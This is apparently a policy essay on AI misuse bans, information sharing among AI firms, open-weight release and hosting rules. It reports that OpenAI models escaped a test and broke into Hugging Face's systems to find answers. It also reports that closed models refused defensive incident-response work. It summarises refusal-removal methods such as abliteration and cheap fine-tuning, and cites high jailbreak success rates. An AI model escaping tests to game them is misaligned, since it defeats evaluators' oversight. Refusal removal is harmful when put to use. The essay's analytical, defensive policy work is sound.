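People could spread propaganda, send phishing emails and break into computers long before chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a released model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines or closed models. They proposed identifying the threat, then asking how large the risk already is, how strong the current defences are, what evidence there is that open models increase the risk, and how easily defenders could respond.

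They applied this to studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most could not answer the question. The question matters for phishing, for example, because a model may write better emails, but an attack also has to get past email filters and the protections on the victim's computer. The same reasoning implies a limit on what a ban can achieve. If AI provides only a fifth of an operation's effectiveness, banned operators can go back to working by hand and still be 80% as effective. With q at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, at least 58% of the harm remains however weak the alternative models are.

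The argument has become harder to apply as models improve. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, partly because good tools already existed and defenders could use the models too. That judgment should be reassessed in light of the Firefox results, because few attackers could previously have produced such attacks for $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues themselves treated marginal risk as something to reassess when the evidence changes.

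Choosing a baseline is a deeper difficulty. If each developer compares a new model only with the best open-weight model already available, every release may look nearly harmless, yet ten releases that each make attackers 5% more effective would together make them 63% more effective. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2023, would capture this cumulative change, but it would also attribute to the latest model abilities that earlier models had already spread. The current baseline is the right one for assessing a single ban, because the banned user will choose from the models that exist now, but the cumulative change matters more for judging whether bans will keep working.

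### What is a few months' lead worth?

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading will fail in the long run, because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. She also argued that it would take increasingly intrusive controls. But after the first frontier model gains a dangerous ability, there is still a delay before that ability becomes widely available. Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and thinks governments and companies should use it to strengthen their defences.

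On this view, monitoring can be worthwhile even if every banned user eventually finds an equally good model. A lead gives defenders little time if attackers can use the leading model too, so provider-level monitoring and bans help protect the buffer. Stolen access weakens this buffer for the same reason. AISI similarly argues that defenders should use the strongest closed models before others can get comparable ones without safeguards.

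The buffer before other models catch up can be short. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software. Four months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although it remained behind on Epoch AI's broader index. Four months is enough for a large software company to fix many flaws, but very little time for a hospital that runs old equipment.

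Uren (2026) went further in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He read them as no longer believing that anyone could limit powerful AI hacking abilities to benign users. Kimi K3's results a month later showed that Uren was premature about the strongest abilities, but GLM-5.3 soon made his point more persuasive.

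Some defenders can't use the lead time because fixing software is slow. The Firefox attacks depended on Mozilla publishing the fix before users had it. Delivering fixes faster would have protected those users, but finding flaws earlier would not have. A lead of four to seven months is useful only where defenders can make such changes within that time, and they face a new deadline with each release of weights.

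## What can companies and governments gain by sharing information?

Someone banned by one AI company starts at the next with a clean record. Companies can prevent this by telling each other whom they have banned and how those people worked. OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to the fake grassroots campaign in Kenya, and OpenAI recognised A2Z in Anthropic's findings only because Anthropic had published them. But a warning helps only if the banned person moves to a company that receives it.

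### What companies can send each other

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a list that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, drew up for companies trying to stop rivals copying their models. The list includes account indicators (such as email addresses and payment details), the network addresses that requests come from, patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. The same information would help a company recognise a fraudster or hacker whom another company had banned.

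A hash is a code computed from a piece of data. Two companies that hash the same phone number in the same way get the same code, so they can compare lists without sending each other the numbers. This protects phone numbers poorly, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers to see which one produced a given code. For better protection, companies can mix in a secret key before hashing, or use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which shows each side only the entries they have in common.

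Prompts are harder to match, because changing one character changes the whole hash. Some operators that Anthropic caught pasted in the same instruction files almost word for word. A hash of the whole file would miss the altered copies, but hashes of each sentence would still match most of the text.

Behaviour is the hardest thing for an operator to change. The publishing software behind GTG-54002, for example, depended on a fixed article format. Another company could search for that format, but it would also find honest publishers who automate their websites.

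A match with one piece of shared information is weak evidence that an account belongs to a banned operator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 banned operators have opened accounts at a company with 50 million ordinary customers. A shared list contains the VPN addresses the operators used, and one ordinary customer in 10,000 uses the same addresses. The list then matches all 100 operators and 5,000 ordinary customers, so about 2% of the matches are correct. Suppose a second clue, such as a way of naming accounts, fits 90% of the operators and 1% of the ordinary customers who matched the list. That leaves 90 operators and 50 ordinary customers, so 64% of the matches are correct. A third clue of the same strength leaves 81 operators and probably no ordinary customers.

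The calculation assumes that the clues are unrelated. But people who use VPNs to get around a location block may also register with foreign phone numbers, so checking for a second clue would clear fewer of them than calculated. A company should therefore treat a match as a reason to review an account, and ban the user only for what it finds there.

Stolen keys are an easier case. The group GTG-50020 held keys from several providers. If the first provider to notice the group had told the others, each could have cancelled its own key without deciding who the thief was.

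### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main channel for this kind of exchange is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, which the Forum described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Six companies took part in the first phase: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

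The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share details of suspected attackers as well as technical traces. Capabilities of concern are dangerous things a model can do, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

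These categories leave out much of the misuse in companies' threat reports. A group using stolen keys clearly fits under threats because its access is unauthorised, but an agency that pays for its own account and uses it to write fake news doesn't obviously fit under any of them. The Forum says it intends the agreement for risks to national security and public safety, and names weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyberattacks. It has also arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about OpenAI's threat reports, so they may still learn of a propaganda campaign that way.

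Frontier Model Forum members may use the information they receive only for the purposes listed in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The nine categories of permitted use include detecting threats, profiling attackers, testing models and improving safeguards. A company could use a tip to look for a suspect among its own customers, but not to plan a competing product.

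The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to prepare guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May the Forum credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of tips, accounts found through them, or mistaken matches. The agreement may have made models harder to jailbreak, but there is no public evidence that it has stopped a banned user from continuing on another model.

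### Sharing against distillation

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to catch competitors distilling their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

Sharing information is useful against distillation because distillers need huge numbers of answers and will take them from whichever strong model is easiest to query. When Zhipu's employees switched from Fable to another American company's model, a warning from Anthropic would have given that company a reason to look for them.

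Sharing information about distillation could also affect self-hosted misuse. If companies make distillation harder, the next open-weight models may be weaker for everyone who downloads them, including people who never had an account with a monitored service. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut this lead to between four and six months. But the American companies have not shown how much of Chinese progress depends on distillation, so nobody knows how many months better sharing would add to the lead.

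The companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate against unauthorised distillation, which US officials estimate costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. They lose almost nothing when a fraudster leaves for a competitor, so they may well share information about distillation more readily than about fraud or propaganda.

### Does antitrust law get in the way?

Antitrust law forbids competitors to jointly refuse to deal with someone, and companies that exchange lists of banned customers can look as if they are doing that. Meserole said that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), his written evidence to Congress in June, he asked for clear guidance on which security information companies may share.

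American companies had the same worry about sharing ordinary cybersecurity information a decade earlier. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gave companies legal protection in 2015. That protection is uncertain because the act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026).

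On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to do something similar for AI. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could defend themselves against an antitrust case by proving that they had shared information in good faith and only to reduce one of six listed risks. They would also need internal controls to keep the information from being used for anything else. AIP's record of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), showed no progress beyond its introduction.

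The bill would help with only some of the misuse that moves between companies. Its list of risks includes chemical, biological and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and hostile use by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security, but not ordinary fraud, abuse images or propaganda for private clients. The bill's protection for sharing information also doesn't cover boycotts. A company that received a tip about a weapons researcher, investigated and decided for itself to close the account would face little legal risk, but companies that agreed in advance to refuse everyone on a list might face more.

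Others doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established companies would use it to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any AI company with a specific concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these remarks, also says the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance.

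The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the supporters who wrote in Just Security, and who helped shape the bill, accept that some sharing is presumably legal already. They complain that company lawyers won't approve it quickly while the rules are unclear. They have a stronger case for an exemption when companies want to agree to delay releasing a model, because an agreement to hold back a product is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. A clear statement like the one from 2014 would probably remove most of the difficulty with sharing tips about banned users.

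### Newer schemes

Several other schemes would share something about AI and security, but none of them is a register of banned users.

| Scheme | What it shares or would share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing centre in the US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Threats to AI security, partly to counter distillation | A proposal; press coverage in April 2026 still described it as something the plan had called for |
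| Gold Eagle (July 2026) | Software flaws that AI has found | Launched by the White House; companies join voluntarily |
| AI threat fusion centre (July 2026) | Government intelligence and companies' knowledge of high-risk misuse | A proposal in an essay |
| SAFE exchange (August 2026) | Failures and near misses involving AI systems | Draft principles, open for public input |

Gold Eagle is the only one of the four that the government has launched. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it to stop companies duplicating work on the same software flaws and to get those flaws fixed (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It includes developers of open-source models, though Reuters reported that officials would not say which ones (*US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). Because Gold Eagle deals with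 flaws and not users, it can't warn a company that a new customer has a history of misuse. But once a flaw is fixed, no attacker can use it, whichever model they run.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed a fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). A fusion centre is an office that combines information from organisations that normally keep it apart. Her main concern is biology. Cyberattacks are common, so companies and agencies have had plenty of practice sharing information about them, but attempts to make biological weapons are rare, and what governments know about them is highly classified.

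An AI company may know that a customer is asking unusual questions about a virus, while an intelligence agency may know that the customer's laboratory has military funding. Neither can judge the case properly alone. For example, Anthropic could describe but not assess the researcher who asked Claude to keep descriptions of toxins vague. By sharing information, a company might even learn that a customer was harmless. The obstacle is trust, which Hersman considers low after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models for 18 days in June.

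An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chip company Nvidia, has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, and publish tests and detection rules based on them. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes a supporter who expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because an AI agent that tries to get past a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE mainly addresses systems that misbehave, and only indirectly people who misuse them. However, it would apply equally to open and closed systems, so it could reach companies that the Forum doesn't.

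Even a popular voluntary scheme can leave many companies out. FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, runs a centre where firms can receive warnings about fraud and cyberattacks without having to contribute any. FINRA's *FIFC Reaches 1,000 Users* reports that more than 1,000 firms had enrolled, nearly a third of FINRA's member firms. About two thirds had not joined, even though the centre is free.

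### Would a banned user ever trigger a mandatory report?

Voluntary sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while mandatory incident reporting goes from a company to an authority after a defined event. The Forum, which draws this distinction, warns that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. That risk is real, although the Forum's members are subject to those duties and so have an interest in keeping the two separate.

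California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three laws define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

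A banned customer who moves to another company fits none of these. GTG-54002 injured nobody, and the model didn't deceive Anthropic. If a banned user later caused mass deaths with another company's model, that company might have to report the deaths, but the report would come too late to prevent them.

State laws set a high bar for mandatory reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even this attack. When the laws do apply, they require little more than the date and a short summary. The report goes to a state agency, so a rival AI company would learn nothing from it that might help it recognise a customer.

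The EU's AI Act defines reportable incidents more broadly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for these developers sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

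Some cases in Anthropic's reports might qualify under the last part of that definition. For example, the hacktivist who used stolen Claude keys took records of people's political opinions, which EU law specially protects. Lawyers could argue about whether the model had led to the theft. Even if it had, the duty would concern only the theft, and the company would not have to warn competitors about the hacktivist.

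Child abuse images are an exception. American law requires online services to report apparent abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which is why Anthropic sends thousands of reports. Each report concerns a particular user, and the centre can pass it to the police even if the user has moved to another service. Lawmakers were able to create this duty because the images themselves are illegal. Asking for a news article in a fixed format is legal, so a similar duty for propaganda would force companies to report people on suspicion.

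Arnold and Llerena want laws to require reports before anyone is harmed, and suggest that companies could combine and anonymise some of them. Regular reports on bans could give the number of serious cases and the share of those users who had been banned before, without naming anyone. This would help governments learn how often bans fail, but would not help catch a particular operator. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for incident reporting, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, but the meeting produced no rule.

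### Lessons from the terrorist-content database

Social media companies have tried sharing on a larger scale. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos, which the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) now runs. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash, and the others can check their own uploads against it. Each company still decides under its own rules what to remove. By 2020 the database held more than 300,000 hashes.

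The shared database faced its hardest early test in March 2019, when a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of which it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 reached the site before being removed. People had cropped, re-recorded and re-edited the video, and Facebook added more than 800 visibly different versions to the shared database. Matching worked well against exact copies but much less well against copies that people had deliberately changed.

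In 2020 almost three quarters of the database's hashes were in a category called "glorification of terrorist acts", which is much harder to judge than a threat or an execution video. Outsiders can't inspect the contents, so they can't check whether members have included news reports or evidence of war crimes. The legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in 2020, because a few large companies in effect decide together what people may post, and nobody outside can hold them to account.

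The database was also limited by which companies joined the group. Telegram, the messaging service that Islamic State supporters relied on for years, was not a member during that time and did not use the database. Extremists banned from the large platforms could therefore regroup there.

The terrorist-content database records files that many people post. Jailbreaks are the closest equivalent in AI because people copy their text. A shared collection of jailbreaks lets each company test its model and block close variants, and it contains no personal information. But a shared list of banned AI users would identify people, and an error would follow a person from one service to the next.

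### Wrongful bans and privacy

Sharing information can spread mistakes from one company to others. A Meta employee wrongly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to an internal list of forbidden images, and Meta's software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions, found in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won, yet the cartoon stayed on the list until the board took up the case. If Meta had shared the entry, other companies could have wrongly removed the cartoon too, and winning an appeal at Meta would not have corrected their copies.

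AI companies also ban some people by mistake, and Anthropic accepts some appeals against its bans. Other people it bans may only have connected from a country it doesn't serve. Another company may be willing to serve them, so sharing Anthropic's full list of banned users would punish them a second time for breaking one company's rule.

Companies could avoid most of these problems by sharing only cases that an investigator has reviewed, such as the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. Each entry should state the reason for the ban and expire after a fixed period. A company that reverses a ban should have to tell everyone who received the entry. A company that bans a user partly because of a shared entry should tell the user so, because otherwise the user will appeal to the wrong company.

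Secrecy makes this harder. Companies don't want to tell real criminals how they were recognised, and operators learn from what companies publish. Sharing information confidentially protects detection methods, but it also hides errors from the people they affect. An independent body could audit a sample of matches without publishing the methods, and the Forum could start by publishing the error rate.

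When someone misuses a stolen account, a careless warning could lead other companies to flag the account's owner instead of the thief. Companies should mark the account as compromised and share the thief's network addresses and habits.

Because tips distort capture-recapture estimates of how much misuse nobody catches, companies would also need to record which bans began with one.

### Who is missing

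Sharing works only among companies that take part. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and also host open-weight models on their cloud services, so the agreement covers part of the hosting market. Groq and Hugging Face, whose keys criminals collect, are not among the six members. If a user banned from ChatGPT moves to a specialist host like these, the host won't learn of the ban through the agreement. The Forum said in February that it would test sharing with non-members, beginning with other developers of advanced models. If the aim is to follow banned users, it would be better to start with hosts.

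Sharing information with Chinese developers is harder. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu run their own services and could ban people there, but American companies are using the Frontier Model Forum partly to catch them distilling American models. Neither side is likely to give the other its detection rules. They might be able to share tips through a government channel about people both governments want to stop, such as criminals stealing from banks or anyone trying to make a pathogen.

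When an operator hosts its own model, no AI company is providing the service, so there is no company that could act on a tip. CopyCop hosted its own models, so it would have published just as many articles if every AI provider had joined the Forum.

The formula for the harm that remains after a ban gives a rough estimate of what sharing can add. In the earlier example of a weaker substitute, if half of those who resume go to a company that receives tips, and the tips stop half of that group for good, the share who resume falls from 80% to 60% and the remaining harm falls from 43% to about 32%. If only a tenth go to such a company, the remaining harm falls to about 41%. The real gain would be smaller in both cases because some of the people caught a second time would move to self-hosting.

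## Can rules on releasing and hosting open-weight models close the gap?

No provider can act on a tip about a self-hosted model, but a developer published its weights and a website distributed them, sometimes after a third party had removed the model's refusals. People who can't run a large model themselves also need an inference host. Governments could set rules for each of these steps, and some of the companies involved already have their own.

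### Decisions before release

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its closed models Fable and Mythos for 18 days. The order worked because the weights had never left the company's control. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model this way, because downloaded copies keep working.

AI companies commonly set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they take extra precautions or hold a model back. A closed provider can set them fairly high because its monitoring will catch some of the misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, argues that developers of open-weight models need stricter thresholds, since without that monitoring everything depends on the decision to release. It follows that developers should also test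 a version of the model without its refusals, because one will probably be circulating soon after release.

Zhipu tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Subscribers could use the model through its own service from the start, but the company planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Zhipu had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening and monitoring.

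The training didn't hold up well either. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test its safeguards.

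Two weeks may be enough to find weak refusals, but software makers can't fix many flaws in that time. Zhipu could have afforded to wait longer because subscribers were paying it in the meantime, but it would have risked losing downloads to Moonshot and other rivals.

Government tests have sometimes come too late to affect a release. Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged the model's safeguards and security to be mixed, came out on 8 July. The assessment was useful to defenders, but by then Zhipu could no longer recall the weights.

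### Safeguards inside the weights

After a model's main training, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests, and other people can cheaply undo this. One method, abliteration, disables the small part of a model's internal machinery that largely determines whether it refuses, leaving most other abilities intact. Another, fine-tuning, trains the model further on chosen examples. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that one team, with 2024 technology, used fine-tuning to strip most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200.

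Some researchers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns from hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web. If developers first remove the documents about a dangerous subject, the model never learns that subject, and an attacker has to teach the subject to the model instead of just unlocking knowledge it already has.

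O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology that could have harmful uses, and a program flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. More than 91% of documents passed this filter. A second, more careful filter could check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

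O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They tested the models on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves, and left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a version of the exam without multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge did not suffer.

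O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out of the training data. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred training steps or fewer, whereas the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do, did not bring the knowledge back.

The filtered models could still answer questions on dangerous topics well when given a passage containing the answer. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, blocked this. But no combination of defences stopped attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The ability to use supplied text also keeps a filtered model useful to vaccine researchers, who can give it the relevant papers.

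A later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that undoing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' models would cost less than $100 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Either requirement can be an obstacle. For example, researchers had to apply for access to the text used in the original attack.

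Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Leaving these out made the larger models clearly worse at viral proteins but barely affected their performance on others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79.

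According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed about 13 times as much text to undo token removal as to undo unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Undoing document removal took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing unlearning.

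Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by both filtering the data and training a small model to be bad at a subject throughout pretraining. Restoring the knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to O'Brien and colleagues' larger models, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which a serious group could still afford.

Nobody knows how these results carry over to the strongest open-weight models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took a growing share of the original training effort as models got larger, but in the token-filtering study it took a shrinking share. Attacks on larger models will take more effort in either case, but how fast that effort grows depends on which finding holds.

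Filtering also works much better for biological weapons, where much of the knowledge is in a recognisable set of documents, than for hacking, which depends largely on programming skill. Zhipu raised its model's ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 on coding and security tasks. It was trying to make the model better at finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than intended. Filtering the pretraining data would not have prevented that. Fake news requires even less specialist knowledge, so there is no obvious material to filter out. Built-in safeguards could therefore delay a would-be biological attacker, but they would do little about the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists who account for most of the cases in the companies' threat reports.

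### Model-hosting sites

Most people who want an open-weight model download it from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models. In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (Heretic is a tool for removing refusals), according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for the news site Transformer. CBS News later found more than 8,000 by searching for "abliterated" alone. Both figures count uploads, so they can include the same model several times in different compressed forms.

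The labels are mostly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models with requests for things like election disinformation and help with crime. The altered models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer, complied as readily as models five times larger.

Hugging Face's content policy bans material designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code, and makes it "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies. In early October the site took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, whose name didn't mention hacking. Users must accept conditions before downloading that model, and the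 uploader says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models that their makers openly promote for cyberattacks also stayed up, including one that is said by its makers to write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one of the models.

The policy is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for, and a model without refusals will help with almost anything. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, says removing the refusals turns a model into "an answering machine" and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals use such models but thinks distributing them freely creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts the benefits outweigh those risks.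 According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation, Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for abliteration, wants a middle way that lets people customise a model without removing every safeguard.

GitHub, where programmers share code, has had to draw a similar line for tools that make fake images and video. It judges them in context, including how the maker markets them, what the documentation contains and which websites they link to. This catches people who advertise a harmful purpose, but an uploader can avoid it by writing a blander description. Hugging Face could instead test each altered model with a standard set of harmful requests and restrict downloads of any model that complies with nearly all of them. Security professionals could still get these models by identifying themselves.

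Removing a model from a site doesn't remove the copies people already have. When Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000. Removing every altered copy of GLM-5.3 would also achieve little while the original stayed available, since anyone with the right tool could make another one.

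Even so, removal might affect a lot of people for a while. According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of all downloads of altered models. If Hugging Face removed those uploaders, many casual users would have to find another source or learn to alter a model themselves, and some would give up. More committed users would find a way around the removal, as the core members of Kiwi Farms did. Download counts overstate the number of users, though, because one person may download the same model several times.

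### What inference hosts do and must do

The strongest open-weight models are too large for most home computers, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Others can pay an inference host to run the models. The host receives their requests and could monitor them for misuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Hosts rarely offer uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that in October 2025 only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, was uncensored. But this protects less than it seems to, because some unaltered models, such as GLM-5.2, refuse very little. Monitoring by hosts therefore matters more than which models they list, but the big specialist hosts, such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, are not known for publishing threat reports like Anthropic's.

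The best public evidence comes from Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets people run models on the site's computers. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual images of people without their consent. In June 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven of them undressed her. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

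AI Forensics also set up its own Space, which recorded requests without producing images. It received 1,081 requests in a week, and 73% of them were sexual. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) involved a minor. Anyone running an image service could have collected the same evidence and acted on it.

The law requires little of hosts. American services must report apparent child abuse images they find, but they don't have to look for them, and no federal law requires a host to search for hackers or propagandists. The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites that store users' uploads, including model-sharing sites, to provide a way to report illegal content. But a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests isn't illegal in itself, so a report about one need not lead to its removal.

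Governments could require large hosts to look for serious misuse, keep records for a limited period and ban offenders. A user banned from Claude would face similar checks when paying for hosted GLM-5.3. The rule would miss anyone using a host in another country or a rented server, and honest customers would lose some privacy. But it would cover people who can't run a strong model themselves. Hosts can also improve their monitoring at any time, whereas a developer can't update weights that people have already downloaded.

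### The argument over open weights

The dispute became heated after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's staff had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed models, which were Anthropic's Opus and Fable according to Fortune (2026), but these refused much of the work because it meant submitting real attack commands.

The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the passwords and keys in the log inside the company. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

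Within days, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. On 24 July technology companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatures by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by the time Microsoft closed the list. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, the main specialist hosts, and OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models.

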